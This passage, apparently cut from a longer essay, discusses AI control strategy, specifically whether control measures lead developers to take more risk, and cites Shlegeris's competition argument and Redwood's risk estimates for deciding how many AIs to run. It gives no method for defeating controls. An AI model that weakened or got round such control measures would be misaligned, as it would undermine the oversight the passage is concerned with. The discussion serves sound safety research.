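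A careful company that gets more done because of control can also spend more on safety, so faster progress need not mean less caution. Shlegeris makes a similar argument about capability research in general, but adds that the effect is weaker than it seems because advances soon reach competitors, who may spend none of the gain on safety.

The reply about competition is convincing for a careless company, which would show little restraint anyway, but much less so for a company or government that would otherwise have held back. The developers most willing to adopt control may therefore also be the ones tempted to take more risk because of it. Developers could partly address this by using Redwood's higher estimate of the true risk, instead of the test result, to decide how many AIs to run and what they may do.
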